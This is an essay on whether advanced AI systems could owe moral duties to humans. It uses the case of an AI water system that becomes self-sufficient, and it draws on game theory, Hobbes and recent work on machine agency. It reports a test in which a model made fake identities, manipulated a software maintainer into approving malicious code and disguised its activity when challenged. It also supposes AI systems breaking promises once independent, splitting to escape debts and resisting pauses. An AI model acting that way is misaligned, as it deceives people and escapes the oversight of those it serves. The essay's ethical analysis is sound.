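# Would advanced AI systems owe moral duties to humans, and under what conditions?

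## What it would mean for an AI system to owe humans something

A moral duty is something an agent must do whether or not it suits the agent. Many scholars have asked what duties humans might have to machines. The reverse question is whether an AI system could have duties to humans, what would give rise to them, and whether they would last once the system was far more powerful than the people it dealt with. Livingston and Risse (2019) ask both what machines owe humans and what humans owe superintelligent machines in *The Future Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Humans and Human Rights*. Most of the relevant theories are much older than computers. They concern promises, contracts and justice, and several assume that the parties need each other.

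Suppose an AI system has run a town's water and electricity for fifteen years, while the townspeople maintained its hardware, paid for its power and corrected its mistakes. In the sixth year, the council considered a cheaper replacement, and the system promised in writing to continue the service for as long as the town wanted it. Relying on that promise, the town kept the system and later scrapped the hand-operated valves that would have let people run the network themselves. The system now has its own generators and repair robots. It can pursue its goals just as well without the town, and would achieve them slightly better if it sent the water elsewhere. Does it owe the town anything?

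No system is in that position today. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that frontier models can finish tasks that take a human expert about a working week, and that the length of those tasks doubles roughly every 3.6 months. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on the ordinary work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. The working-week figure also measures the difficulty of a task, not how long a system can act on its own, as the evaluation group METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

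### Duties and the people they run to

If the system owes it to the town to keep the water running, then cutting the water off would wrong the town as well as being bad. Jonker (2020), in *Directed Duties and Moral Repair*, illustrates the difference with a promise to help a friend, Stephanie, move house. The promiser ought to turn up, but also owes it to Stephanie to turn up, so staying at home wrongs her as well as being wrong. Philosophers call this a directed duty, meaning a duty that one party owes to another in particular, so that breaking it wrongs that party.

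A duty also works differently from an ordinary reason. Suppose an old friend happens to be in town on the day of the move. The promise gives the promiser a reason to set certain competing reasons aside, however attractive they are. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz called such reasons exclusionary. Jonker thinks that treating the promise as merely a stronger reason than the friend's visit misses what it is like to take a duty seriously. If the town's system weighs the value of using the water elsewhere against the drawbacks of breaking its promise, it is treating the promise as an ordinary reason. It may well keep the water on for years by that method, but it would stop as soon as the value of using the water elsewhere outweighed those drawbacks.

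Some duties are undirected, meaning that they are not owed to anyone. Cutting down a redwood just for fun seems wrong, an example Jonker takes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, but a person need not owe it to anyone to leave the tree standing. Someone could similarly hold that a powerful AI system ought to spare humanity because humanity is valuable and it would be wrong to waste it. The system could fulfil that duty without owing humans anything.

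*Directed Duties* (May 2015) discusses three kinds of theory about what the townspeople would have that the redwood lacks if the system owed its duty to them. These theories hold that a duty is owed to whoever has control over it, whoever has the standing to demand it, or whoever has interests at stake. Control here means the authority to release the other party, so the council could let the system off its promise even though nobody in town could force the system to keep it. Jonker objects to the demand theory because outsiders may also insist on a duty, and do well to insist when the victim is too timid to speak up. On Jonker's own account, the person to whom the duty was owed is the proper recipient of apology and redress after a breach, and only that person can accept the apology and forgive. None of this requires the victim to be strong, so a town that can no longer enforce anything could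 still be the party to whom the system should answer.

Some people don't think it matters to whom a duty is owed. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, may regard talk of owing as a useful way to get people to produce good outcomes. On that view, the question about the town becomes how best to use the water.

A moral agent is a being that can have duties and can do wrong by breaking them. A moral patient is a being that others can owe duties to and can wrong. In *Agents versus recipients*, Haksar (1998), who calls patients "recipients", notes that for Kantians only persons are agents or patients, while utilitarians extend consideration to every creature that feels, so a dog can be wronged even though it cannot do wrong. The townspeople count as patients on both views. The doubt is about whether the system is an agent, because only agents can owe anything. Whether it must also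 be a patient is in dispute. Haksar thinks that even robots and corporations could be agents without being patients only in a weak sense of "agent". In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) leave open the possibility of a future system with limited moral agency and no consciousness, which would owe duties to others without being owed any.

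### Design, liability, prudence and obligation

Anyone watching the system during those fifteen years would have seen it keep the water running. Several quite different facts could explain why it did.

An AI system may behave well because its engineers built it to, and that alone doesn't establish that it has a duty. A safety valve opens under pressure because somebody designed it to. If it sticks, it has failed but has done nothing wrong, and complaints go to the manufacturer. Good design doesn't rule out a duty either, just as a good upbringing doesn't cancel a person's duties. In an interview with Katrien Devolder, the philosopher Peter Railton expects machines to become sensitive to moral considerations through experience rather than through their programmers' rules. That would explain where their good behaviour comes from, but it wouldn't establish a duty.

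The law may enforce the promise. A court could order the company that operates the system to pay damages, and a legislature could perhaps make the system itself liable, as legislatures have done with companies. Railton tells Devolder that an artificial agent which contracts for a service already has an obligation in this sense, because it must meet the terms or lose the contract, whether or not it feels guilt. But legal liability and moral duty do not always coincide. Under strict liability, a firm pays for harm that it took every care to avoid, and someone who breaks a casual promise to a friend wrongs the friend without giving a court any reason to act. If the town's system moved its operations beyond the reach of every court, nobody could enforce its liability, but that would not settle whether it had wronged anybody.

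Or the system may keep the water on because it needs the town. This reason is prudential, meaning that it rests on the agent's own goals or advantage. The system has prudential reasons to serve the town for as long as it depends on the town for spare parts, electricity and the council's goodwill. Its long-term interests may give it reason to be honest for decades, but only while honesty serves those interests.

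A moral obligation, if the system has one, would hold even when nothing else gave the system a reason to supply the town. That is why the case includes generators and repair robots, which would let the system manage without the town. While the system depends on the town, its training, the law, its interests and any duty it has all favour the same conduct, so its record of reliable service cannot show which of them explains that conduct. People who only want to know whether there will be water tomorrow may reasonably care more about the system's design and self-interest than about duty, since agents sometimes break their duties. But someone who says that the system *owes* the town its water is making a further claim, which a good record is not enough to support.

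### The prisoner's dilemma

Much of the argument about prudence and duty relies on the prisoner's dilemma. In the story that gave the game its name, a prosecutor holds two prisoners apart and offers each a deal for confessing. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both confess than if both keep quiet. The town and its system can play the same game. In an early year, each might have to decide whether to do its share of the work without knowing what the other will do. The town's share is maintenance and power, and the system's share is running the network. Cooperating means doing one's share, and defecting means taking the benefit without doing the work.

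| | Town cooperates | Town defects |
|---|---|---|
| System cooperates | system 3, town 3 | system 0, town 5 |
| System defects | system 5, town 0 | system 1, town 1 |

If the town cooperates, the system gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If the town defects, the system gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. So defecting is better for the system whatever the town does, and since the table is symmetrical, the same is true for the town. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, when they would have got 3 each by cooperating.

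The exact payoffs matter less than their order, from highest to lowest: 5 for defecting alone, 3 for joint cooperation, 1 for joint defection, and 0 for being exploited. With these numbers, steady cooperation also beats taking turns exploiting each other, which would give each side an average of 2.5 a round. The players don't have to be selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) notes that the problem arises for agents pursuing any goals, as long as the payoffs have this structure, so an AI system that cared only about proving theorems could face it too. Ordinary trade can have the same structure. Bill has a blue cap and wants a red one, Rose has a red cap and wants a blue one, and each would do best by getting the other's cap without giving anything in return.

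In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play such a game 100 times in a row. The players did not settle into constant defection. John Nash commented that this did not make defection irrational in a game played only once, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits his brief remarks with anticipating a good deal of later theory about repeated play. The philosopher David Gauthier made the game central to moral theory. On his view, very roughly, a moral rule is what raises both players' payoffs from 1 to 3 when each one's private calculation would leave them at 1.

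Suppose that the system with its own generators now gets 3 when neither side cooperates, because it no longer needs anything from the town, while its other payoffs stay the same. The town would still much prefer joint cooperation to joint defection, but the system would be indifferent between them. This is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, which requires both players to prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. A rule justified by the gain it brings to both sides therefore no longer has that justification for the system.

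### Two families of answers

Some answers trace duties to cooperation. Thomas Hobbes gave the classic version, and Railton, talking to Devolder, extends a version to artificial agents that can reach their goals better together with people than alone. The strictest version is mutual advantage theory, the view that moral rules, or rules of justice, bind only those who all gain from having them. But duties could also come from what the parties have already done together. Margaret Gilbert, whose view Jonker describes and rejects, holds that the right to demand something of another comes from a joint commitment between the two, and she accepts that strangers therefore have no moral rights of this sort against each other. In the town's case, the answer depends on where the duty comes from. If it rests on continuing gain, it ended when the generators started up. If it rests on the promise, or on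 the valves that the town scrapped because of that promise, the system's independence may make no difference.

On the other family of views, the system could owe people something whether or not anyone gains from it. Jonker remarks that burning down Stephanie's house wrongs her even if she is a stranger to the arsonist. Kantians would say this is because she is a person and an end in herself, and utilitarians would point to what she feels. Contractualism, associated with Scanlon, holds that right conduct follows principles no one could reasonably reject, whatever bargaining power each person has. Views like these protect a town even if it has nothing to offer the system or has never dealt with it. They are harder to apply to the details of this case. A duty not to harm strangers is easier to defend than a duty to keep supplying them with water, and it is not obvious which duty the system would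 break by diverting the supply from people who can no longer work the valves themselves.

Whether the system owes the town anything then depends on how it fares against a series of tests:

1. Can the system have duties at all? If it is only a very elaborate safety valve, it owes nobody anything, and the responsibility lies with people.
2. If it can have duties, does working with people create any, and does the promise, the town's reliance on it or the shared gain do the creating?
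3. Is it rational for the system to keep an agreement when breaking it would pay 5 and keeping it pays 3? Experiments on how present systems cooperate and keep promises bear on what such systems would do, though not directly on what they should do.
4. Does a duty survive when one side has become so strong that it could simply take what it wants?
5. When people have nothing left to trade, does the system still gain by keeping them around, or have some other reason of its own for restraint?
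6. Would it have duties to people even if the two had never cooperated?
7. Does any duty, from whatever source, bind a system that understands it perfectly well and does not care?

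## Whether an AI system can have duties at all

The town's water system can owe people something only if it is the kind of thing that can have duties. If a gust of wind or a giraffe flattens a house, the owner suffers a loss but nobody has wronged them, whereas a neighbour who flattens it on purpose has done wrong. *On Artificial Moral Agency*, an Oxford doctoral thesis (Semler, 2025), uses a case like this to ask what we should say when an AI system causes the damage.

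Semler finds eight meanings of "moral agency" in the literature, including having obligations, deserving praise and blame, and being answerable to others, and thinks that at least some of them can be present without the others. To wrong the town, the system only has to be able to have obligations and break them. Blaming it could still be pointless, and it might have no rights of its own.

Philosophers disagree about what an AI system would need in order to have obligations. Some say it would need consciousness or feeling. Others say it would need a certain pattern of behaviour, a status given to it by society, or the ability to answer to the people it deals with. Two cases outside AI help in choosing among these views. A corporation can owe its pensioners money although it feels nothing, and a swindler who never feels guilty still seems to owe his victims what he took.

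| Condition | Corporation | Swindler without guilt | AI systems in 2026 | Future AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness or feeling | Fails, unless its members' feelings count | Passes, unless the test is guilt itself | Doubtful | Depends on whether machines can be conscious |
| Interactivity, autonomy, adaptability | Passes | Passes | Pass | Pass |
| A status that society assigns | Passes | Passes | Mostly fail | Depends on what people decide |
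| Ability to answer to others | Passes, through its officers | Disputed | Doubtful | Could pass |

### Consciousness and feeling

The philosopher Kenneth Himma argued in 2009 that the usual requirements for moral agency, such as choosing freely and knowing right from wrong, all presuppose consciousness. On that view, a machine could have duties only if it could be conscious. Carissa Véliz made a more specific argument in a 2021 paper on "moral zombies", imaginary beings that behave just like moral people but have no inner experience. Véliz thinks a being must have felt pain to understand what it means to hurt someone. On this account, something that feels nothing can rank outcomes but can't value any of them, so it can't act for moral reasons.

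This argument works best for cruelty, since a being that had never felt pain or fear might well miss what is bad about torture. It is less convincing for promises. To understand why breaking its promise would wrong the town, the system has to grasp that the council asked for an assurance, got one, and scrapped the valves because of it. It isn't obvious that this takes any memory of pain. Véliz could answer that the system would know all these facts and still not see why they matter. But that objection is partly that the system doesn't care, and an agent can understand a duty without caring about it.

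Corporations seem to be a counterexample to the view that only conscious beings can have duties, since they feel nothing and have debts. Whether they are one depends on an old dispute, which *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) reviews. Peter French argued in 1979 that a company's organisation chart and decision-making rules turn the acts of individuals into a decision of the company itself. Manuel Velasquez objected that the acts always originate in the members, whose conscious minds contain the only real intentions, and that a company has intentions only in an "as if" sense. If Velasquez is right, a company's moral debts are really those of conscious people, and an AI system with no members has no such people to bear its debts. But it is hard for Velasquez to say which people owe a company's debts. A company may have replaced its whole staff since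 it promised pensions, and it would be odd to tell a clerk who joined last month that she now owes part of them.

The swindler can suffer, so he passes Véliz's test. He would be ruled out only if moral agency required guilt or empathy in particular. Semler traces the disagreement over whether it requires such feelings to Hume, who stressed emotion, and Kant, who stressed reason, and it continues today in arguments about psychopaths. Still, if a man borrows money from a friend and feels nothing about keeping it, most people would say that he owes it. His lack of guilt may affect how we should blame him, but it doesn't cancel the debt.

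### Semler's argument

Semler, whose supervisors included Véliz, rejects the consciousness condition but still concludes that existing AI systems aren't moral agents. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A being doesn't need phenomenal consciousness, meaning inner experience, either to have moral agency or to exercise it.
2. There are two types of moral agent. A deontic moral agent can act wrongly. A responsible moral agent can also bear responsibility for what it does, which makes it a fully fledged moral agent.
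3. Moral agency takes the capacity for intentional action, and intentional action takes mental states such as beliefs and desires.
4. Existing AI systems have no mental states. Semler argues that this holds on an interpretivist view, where roughly a thing has beliefs if treating it as a believer makes the best sense of its behaviour. It also holds on a representationalist view, where beliefs are inner states that represent the world in the right way.
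5. Moral agency also takes responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding, and existing systems have at most a minimal level of the competence involved.
6. So AI systems could be moral agents in principle, but existing ones are not.

Semler motivates a functionalist approach by imagining an extraterrestrial called TJ, who speaks English and interacts with people, but whose brain scientists find to be made of gummy worms. On this approach, TJ's moral agency depends on whether TJ has the relevant capacities, and the brain's material doesn't settle that. Semler also warns against assuming that a being must be a moral patient before it can be a moral agent, because that would beg the question.

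The distinction in step 2 is the most useful part for the town example. A ten-year-old who breaks a promise to a friend has arguably wronged the friend, though we wouldn't hold the child responsible as we would an adult. Similarly, if the water system were only a deontic agent, it could still owe the town its water. Much of the resistance to machine duties comes from the thought that blaming or punishing software is silly, but someone who agrees can still ask whether the software did wrong.

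Steps 4 and 5 concern the systems that existed when Semler submitted the thesis in January 2025, and newer systems make those steps harder to defend. Fourie cites a report by the UK's AI Security Institute on a cybersecurity test of Mythos 5, which Anthropic had not yet released. The model researched the people who maintained a piece of software, created several fake identities, and tried to manipulate one maintainer into approving malicious code. When someone challenged it, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. This behaviour is hard to describe without mentioning what the model was trying to achieve and what it expected the maintainer to believe. On an interpretivist view, that counts in favour of the model having beliefs and goals.

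Other theories would be harder to satisfy. Fourie describes "enactivist" philosophers, who tie agency to the way living things separate themselves from their surroundings and keep themselves alive. Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros applied that standard in 2025 and concluded that large language models aren't agents. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) proposes agency, self-awareness and theory of mind (the ability to model what others think) as conditions for being a person, and finds the evidence inconclusive on whether AI systems of that time met them.

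Even if Mythos 5 had goals, the test didn't show that it had moral understanding. Hiding what it had done suggests that the model could predict an objection. Con artists can do that too, yet they still have duties to other people, so the deception doesn't count against moral agency either. The test leaves open whether the model could treat the maintainer's objection as a reason to stop rather than an obstacle.

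### Behaviour and status

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed much less demanding criteria in 2004. As Fourie explains them, an agent and its environment must act on each other (interactivity), the agent must be able to change its state without a direct outside cause (autonomy), and it must be able to change the rules by which it changes state (adaptability). Floridi and Sanders consider any agent that meets these criteria and can do good or harm a moral agent, whether or not it has a mind.

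Corporations, swindlers and today's AI systems easily meet Floridi and Sanders's criteria for moral agency. So does a learning thermostat in a nursing home, which responds to the temperature, switches on by itself at dawn, revises its schedule as it learns, and could freeze the residents. Floridi and Sanders can accept this because they separate being a source of harm from being responsible for it. Their criteria may be a good guide to which machines need watching. But nobody thinks the thermostat owes the residents an apology, and the town wants to know whether its system is any different.

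The computer scientist Joanna Bryson defines a moral agent as whatever a society holds responsible for its actions. In her view, no fact about machines settles whether they should have that status, since people choose both how to build AI systems and how to treat them. Bryson thinks we could make them moral agents but would be unwise to, and that responsibility for what they do should stay with their owners, operators and manufacturers. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) also leave the decision to societies, but are more willing to experiment. They describe personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies confer to solve practical problems, and they would let societies confer parts of it separately. For example, an AI system could be made subject to sanctions when a contract goes wrong.

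Most societies have not given AI systems such status, and there is little demand for it. *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) cites a June 2026 poll in which 77% of registered voters said people should always treat AI as a tool under human control, while 11% thought advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood.

The status view is hard to fault as an account of legal duties. A company has its legal duties because legislatures and courts assigned them. But the view has an awkward consequence when applied to moral duties. Imagine a country that excuses landlords from every duty to their tenants. On the status view, a landlord there who lets a family freeze does no wrong, since nobody in the country holds him responsible. Bryson allows for criticism of such a country by some chosen measure, such as equality, but the family would presumably say that the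 landlord wronged them, whatever their neighbours thought. The status view also makes it matter who assigns the duties. A self-sufficient AI system might one day deal mostly with other machines. If they assigned it no duties to people, the status view would give people no obvious way to say that the machines were mistaken.

### Answering to the town

The philosopher Stephen Darwall holds that to owe someone something is to be accountable to them for it. They have the authority to demand it, and the agent that owes it must be able to recognise the demand as legitimate and hold itself to it. This fits Jonker's view that apology and redress should go to the wronged party.

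Answerability sorts the familiar cases better than the other three conditions. A corporation can answer for its conduct through its officers, who receive complaints, admit fault and pay compensation. The swindler can follow his victim's complaint and reply to it, though philosophers disagree about whether someone who hears every moral demand as a threat really recognises it. The thermostat and the giraffe can do none of these things.

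Current chatbots apologize fluently, but this is very little evidence that they can answer for what they do. After xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler in the summer of 2025, the company attributed the posts to a code update that was independent of the model, and the apology appeared under Grok's own name. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Stanger and Schneier, 2026) describes this alongside several lawsuits in which AI companies tried to avoid liability. An apology would not be enough for the town's system to answer for its promise. It would also have to connect the complaint with what it had promised, change how it runs the pumps because the complaint was justified, and make up for the lost water out of resources it controls.

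Brakel doubts that an AI system can take responsibility in any meaningful sense, because nobody knows whether a fine or the threat of being switched off works on software as it does on people. The law professor Wulf Kaal gives a partial answer in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Kaal on Legal Rights for Intelligent Agents* (2026). Under certain conditions, the risk of losing a reputation it has earned can discourage an AI agent from misconduct. That risk may even make the agent better off accepting a temporary pause than resisting one, although the prospect of an indefinite pause weakens this incentive and can reverse it. Such incentives matter a good deal for controlling AI systems, but less for whether they have duties, since a promise can bind even when nobody can enforce it.

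### Making moral law together

Brand and Nannini (2023), in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, argue that no machine could share moral duties with humans. They start from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's point that a demand has authority only if it also binds the person who makes it. One person can invoke French law against another only if the other person is subject to it, and whoever invokes it accepts being bound by it too. On this account, moral duties work the same way because the parties make the law together and each would have to accept it in the other's place. Someone who asks a bank to judge a loan application on its merits must agree that the banker could demand the same if their positions were reversed.

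Brand and Nannini add that parties can trade places in this way only if they have the same basic makeup. On their view, AI systems don't justify what they do by moral norms as humans do, and they don't face death or insecurity. So AI systems can't trade places with humans, take part in making moral law, or have duties.

The step about makeup is the weak one. People trade places in thought, and doing so seems to require the ability to see that a reason would still hold if the roles were reversed. Brand and Nannini's own example counts against this step, because they say that the bank, along with its employees, owes the applicant fair treatment, and a bank doesn't fear death. They could reply that a bank is a group of people. But they also name "being a human being" as the shared quality behind any duty that involves humans, which makes their conclusion true almost by definition. That requirement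 would also rule out TJ, even after fifty years of kept promises.

The town and the system have actually traded places. In the early years, the system depended on the town for power and hardware repairs, and now the town depends on the system for water. If the system could insist then that the town do its share, it already had what it needs to understand the same demand from the town.

So the argument doesn't show that machines cannot have duties. Brand and Nannini also require both parties to recognise each other's position and share reasons, and that requirement still applies. It is close to Darwall's, and a system that merely produced the right words would not meet it.

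### Which system owes the water?

A person who makes a promise is usually easy to identify later. Suppose the town's system runs as three thousand instances (separate running copies of the same trained model). One instance wrote the promise in the sixth year, finished its task and shut down a few minutes later. Engineers have since retrained the model twice, and a school abroad uses another copy to plan its timetable.

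The promise can't sensibly belong to the instance that wrote it, because it would then have lapsed within minutes, and no system built this way could ever make a lasting promise. Nor can it sensibly belong to the trained model, because the copy in the school would then owe water to the town.

Companies suggest a better answer to who owes the duty. A water company can replace its staff and move its headquarters and still owe its customers water, because the organisation continues, with its records, assets and contracts. In the town, the duty would similarly belong to the continuing operation that keeps the records, runs the network and controls the pumps. Whichever instance is working at a given time acts for that operation, as a night manager acts for a company. The school's copy plays no part in the operation, so it would not owe the duty.

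Retraining is a harder case. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, warns that AI systems whose memories, values and personality change radically might challenge our ethics of accountability. But people change too, and someone who converts to a new religion still has to repay their mortgage. Promises would be of little use if they lapsed whenever the promiser's values changed. If retraining erased a system's memory of a promise, the system might have an excuse for not keeping it until someone showed it a record, but the promise would still be binding.

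If the engineers replaced the model with an unrelated one, then on the company analogy the new model would take over the promise when it took over the pumps. A critic could fairly object that the waterworks then owes the town water, and no AI system does. This objection is hard to answer. Perhaps such a duty can belong only to an organisation that an AI system runs, and not to the system itself.

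Splitting and merging make matters worse. Schwitzgebel's more recent draft, *Strange Intelligence*, discusses "fission-fusion monsters", AI persons who can divide and merge at will. The earlier article points out that such a being could divide tactically to collect extra votes or benefits. A debtor could divide to escape its debts. The town's system, for example, might copy itself, give one copy the generators, leave the promise with the other and shut that one down. Courts have rules against debtors who move their assets into a new company to keep them from creditors, and the moral case seems no different. If two systems descend from the one that promised, and either could supply the water, the natural rule is that both owe it until one delivers. A merged system would inherit the promises of both its predecessors, including any that conflict.

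Engineers can also restore a system to an earlier state. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026) analyses legal clauses that AI agents drafted over 40 sessions. Thirteen clauses dealt with such rollbacks, and some clauses required the agent's consent before anyone rolled it back, merged it, split it or rewrote its values. Those rules protect the system. The town would also want a rule that a promise the system made in its sixth year still holds after engineers restore it to its fifth-year state.

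### The case against machine persons

Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue against recognising AI systems as either of the two kinds of person in law. Natural persons, such as humans, have rights because of what they are. Hoel and Aguirre think a natural person must have a unified consciousness that lasts over time and includes good and bad experiences. They doubt that current neural networks are conscious, given their architecture. They also think that any consciousness these networks did have would be the wrong kind, and that this problem is getting worse as frontier systems become more like swarms.

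Juristic persons, such as companies, have rights because the arrangement is useful. Delaware is exploring a company-like entity that an AI agent would run entirely by itself. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, warns that such an agent would inherit the rights companies have built up over centuries, including the right to spend money on elections. Some systems would use any rights they had to press for more, and if AI systems could vote, their copies would soon outnumber people.

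Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, reply to the worry about control by arguing that even if some future AI systems were natural persons, US law would allow a mandatory off-switch that suspends a system reversibly and keeps its weights and state. That may be right, but a better reply for the town is that a system can have duties without having rights. The water system could owe the town its supply without having a vote, any property or a claim to go on existing. Formosa and colleagues left room for such an agent. Hoel and Aguirre's argument about consciousness concerns who deserves human-like rights, and their argument about consequences gives lawmakers a reason for caution. Neither argument shows that the system would do no wrong by cutting off the water.

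Hoel and Aguirre can reply that legal duties tend to bring legal powers, because a system can't pay compensation unless it owns something, or sign a contract unless the law lets it. Once it has those powers, the slide they fear could begin. This is a good reason to be wary of giving AI systems legal duties. But a system doesn't need legal powers to fulfil a moral duty to keep the water running, only control of the pumps.

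### If the system cannot owe anything

Anyone arguing that the town's system owes the town water must first show that the system acts on something like beliefs and goals of its own, that it can take a complaint as a reason to change what it does, and that it will still exist when the duty has to be carried out. They don't need to show that it is conscious, unless Himma and Véliz are right. Nobody has shown that the systems of 2026 can take complaints as reasons, so it would be premature to say that they owe anyone anything. It remains possible that future systems will have duties.

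If AI systems can't have duties, responsibility rests with their makers and users. Companies have sometimes resisted this. Stanger and Schneier report that Character.AI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit by the mother of a fourteen-year-old who killed himself after months of conversation with its chatbot. The company argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech and that product-liability law didn't apply because the chatbot was a service. In May 2025 the judge accepted neither argument. Techdirt, a technology blog, reported in July 2026 that a Munich court had held Google directly liable for false claims in its AI-generated search summaries, because the summaries were Google's own content.

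Brakel fears that machine personhood would let firms escape responsibility, since a firm could set up an AI entity, have it take the risky decisions and let it fail when things went wrong. But holding the system responsible doesn't have to make the firm less responsible. If an accountant embezzles and the employer ignored the warnings, both have done wrong.

If the town's system can't owe anything, the townspeople's complaint is against the company that built it and let it write promises, and perhaps the council that scrapped the valves. They may well be right to blame both. But once the system has its own generators and repair robots, neither the company nor the council may be able to turn the water back on.

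## How cooperation could give AI systems duties

If the town's water system can have duties, it may owe the town something because the two have worked together. The classic source for this idea is Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), which derives rules such as keeping promises from what people need in order to survive. Peter Railton extended the argument to machines in his 2022 Uehiro Lectures at Oxford. Hobbes was thinking of civil war and Railton mostly of self-driving cars, but the argument runs in much the same way:

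1. Agents with different goals keep meeting, and each can help or hinder the others.
2. If each looks only for its own best payoff in the encounter at hand, they all defect and all do badly.
3. They do better if they open with cooperation, return it, forgive those who mend their ways, and guard their reputations.
4. Such cooperation lasts only if the agents mostly avoid harming and deceiving each other and keep their promises.
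5. An AI system that takes part in the cooperation is therefore under those norms too.

Steps 1 to 4 are about what works. Duty comes in only at step 5, where the argument is easiest to attack.

### Hobbes's laws of nature

Hobbes starts with people who have no government. In *Of the First and Second Naturall Lawes, and of Contracts*, chapter 14 of *Leviathan*, he gives each of them a right to use anything they judge necessary to stay alive, even other people's bodies. Nobody is safe while everyone has that right, so Hobbes thinks people have reason to follow certain rules, which he calls laws of nature. These rules forbid people to do what would destroy their own lives or their means of preserving them. The first is to seek peace wherever there is hope of getting it, and to fight only where there is none. The second is to give up that right if others will do the same, and to be content with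 as much freedom against others as one would allow them against oneself.

For Hobbes, duties begin when people give up this right. Someone who has granted a right to another person is "obliged" not to prevent that person from enjoying it. Hobbes compares breaking a promise to contradicting oneself in a debate, because the promise-breaker undoes what he freely did. The grant also covers whatever the other person needs to use the right, so someone who sells a mill can't divert the stream that drives it. Similarly, an AI system that had promised a town its water would presumably also have promised the use of the pumps needed to supply it.

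The third law, in the next chapter, *Of Other Lawes of Nature*, is to keep covenants, which are agreements that at least one side is to carry out later. Further laws require people to be grateful for gifts, accommodate one another, pardon offenders who repent, punish only for future good, and treat others as equals.

Hobbes also holds that breaking a covenant wrongs the party it was made with. If a master tells his servant to pay a stranger and the servant doesn't, the stranger loses the money, but the servant has wronged the master. By the same reasoning, if the council accepted the system's promise on the town's behalf, the system would wrong the town by breaking it, even if a visitor in the local hospital suffered the greatest loss. The duty would therefore be a directed one, owed to the town. The council could also release the system from it, since Hobbes holds that a covenant ends when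 it is performed or forgiven.

Hobbes rules out covenants with animals because they don't understand speech and so can't accept or transfer a right. The town's system exchanged written terms with the council, so this reason doesn't rule out a covenant with it unless it only appeared to understand the terms. Kiener, in *Peter Railton’s Uehiro Lectures 2022*, points out that Hobbes defined reason as a kind of reckoning, the adding and subtracting of consequences, which machines can also do.

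### The reply to the Foole

Hobbes has a character he calls the Foole raise the obvious challenge. The Foole accepts that people make covenants and that breaking one is called injustice. But he can't see why breaking a covenant should be against reason when doing so benefits the person who breaks it, especially if the gain, such as a kingdom, would put that person beyond everyone else's power.

Hobbes limits his answer to cases where the other side has already performed or where some power can make both sides perform. He then argues that we should judge a choice by what the agent could foresee, so a reckless act is still unwise if it happens to turn out well. In a state of war, he says, nobody can survive without allies. A man who breaks his covenant shows that he thinks doing so is reasonable, so an alliance would accept or keep him only by mistake, and he can't reasonably count on that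 mistake.

This is a good answer to someone who cheats openly and often, but a weaker one to a careful person who breaks a single promise that nobody will ever hear about. It also assumes that the cheat needs allies, and an AI system with its own generators and repair robots may not need them. Hobbes also says that by "against reason" he means against the person's own benefit, so he has shown at most that the Foole is imprudent.

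### The arithmetic of repetition

Game theorists can measure how much losing a partner matters. In one version of the town's dilemma, with the same payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the town and its system play round after round with no fixed end, and a single defection by either ends their cooperation for good.

A defector gets 5 instead of 3 in the present round, a gain of 2, but gets 1 instead of 3 in every later round, a loss of 2 each time. Let *d* be how much the defector values the next round relative to the present one, so that *d* = 0.9 means a payoff next round counts for 90% of the same payoff now. The later losses then add up to 2*d* + 2*d*² + 2*d*³ + …, or 2*d*/(1 − *d*), which equals the gain of 2 when *d* = 0.5. Cooperation therefore holds if each side values the next round at least half as much as the present one. The general formula divides the gain from defecting by the gap between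 the best payoff and the penalty payoff, and gives the same threshold of (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

At *d* = 0.9, lasting cooperation is worth 30 and defecting 14. At *d* = 0.25, cooperating is worth 4 and defecting about 5.3. A low *d* can mean that the agent is impatient or that the game may well end soon. Even an agent that gave full weight to the future would have a *d* of 0.5 if each round had an even chance of being the last.

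The threshold changes if the players treat defection differently, or care about each other:

| Situation | Lowest *d* at which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| One defection ends cooperation for good | 0.50 |
| The same, but only half of all defections come to light | 0.67 |
| The victim pardons the defector after one round in which neither cooperates | 1.00 |
| The victim pardons the defector after one round in which the defector does its share and gets nothing back | 0.67 |
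| One defection ends cooperation for good, and each side gives the other's payoff a fifth of the weight of its own | 0.37 |

Easy forgiveness is a bad idea with these payoffs. If a defector gains 2 now and loses only 2 in the next round, anyone who discounts the future at all does better by defecting. Hobbes's law of pardon requires the offender to repent and give some security for the future. A round of working for nothing would be such security, because the offender would lose 3.

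The arithmetic leaves two gaps. Constant defection by both sides is also stable, since neither gains by being the only one to cooperate, so the threshold can't explain how cooperation starts. The result also depends on the game having no known end. If both players know which round is the last, each will defect in it, because the other can't retaliate afterwards. Nothing they do in the second-to-last round can then affect the last, so they defect in that round too, and so on back to the first. In his third lecture, Railton describes players who reason this way and give up a whole year's cooperation because they are worried about the final round. If the town's system had known from the start exactly when its generators would arrive, it could have used the same reasoning to defect in its first year.

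### Railton's reasonable agents

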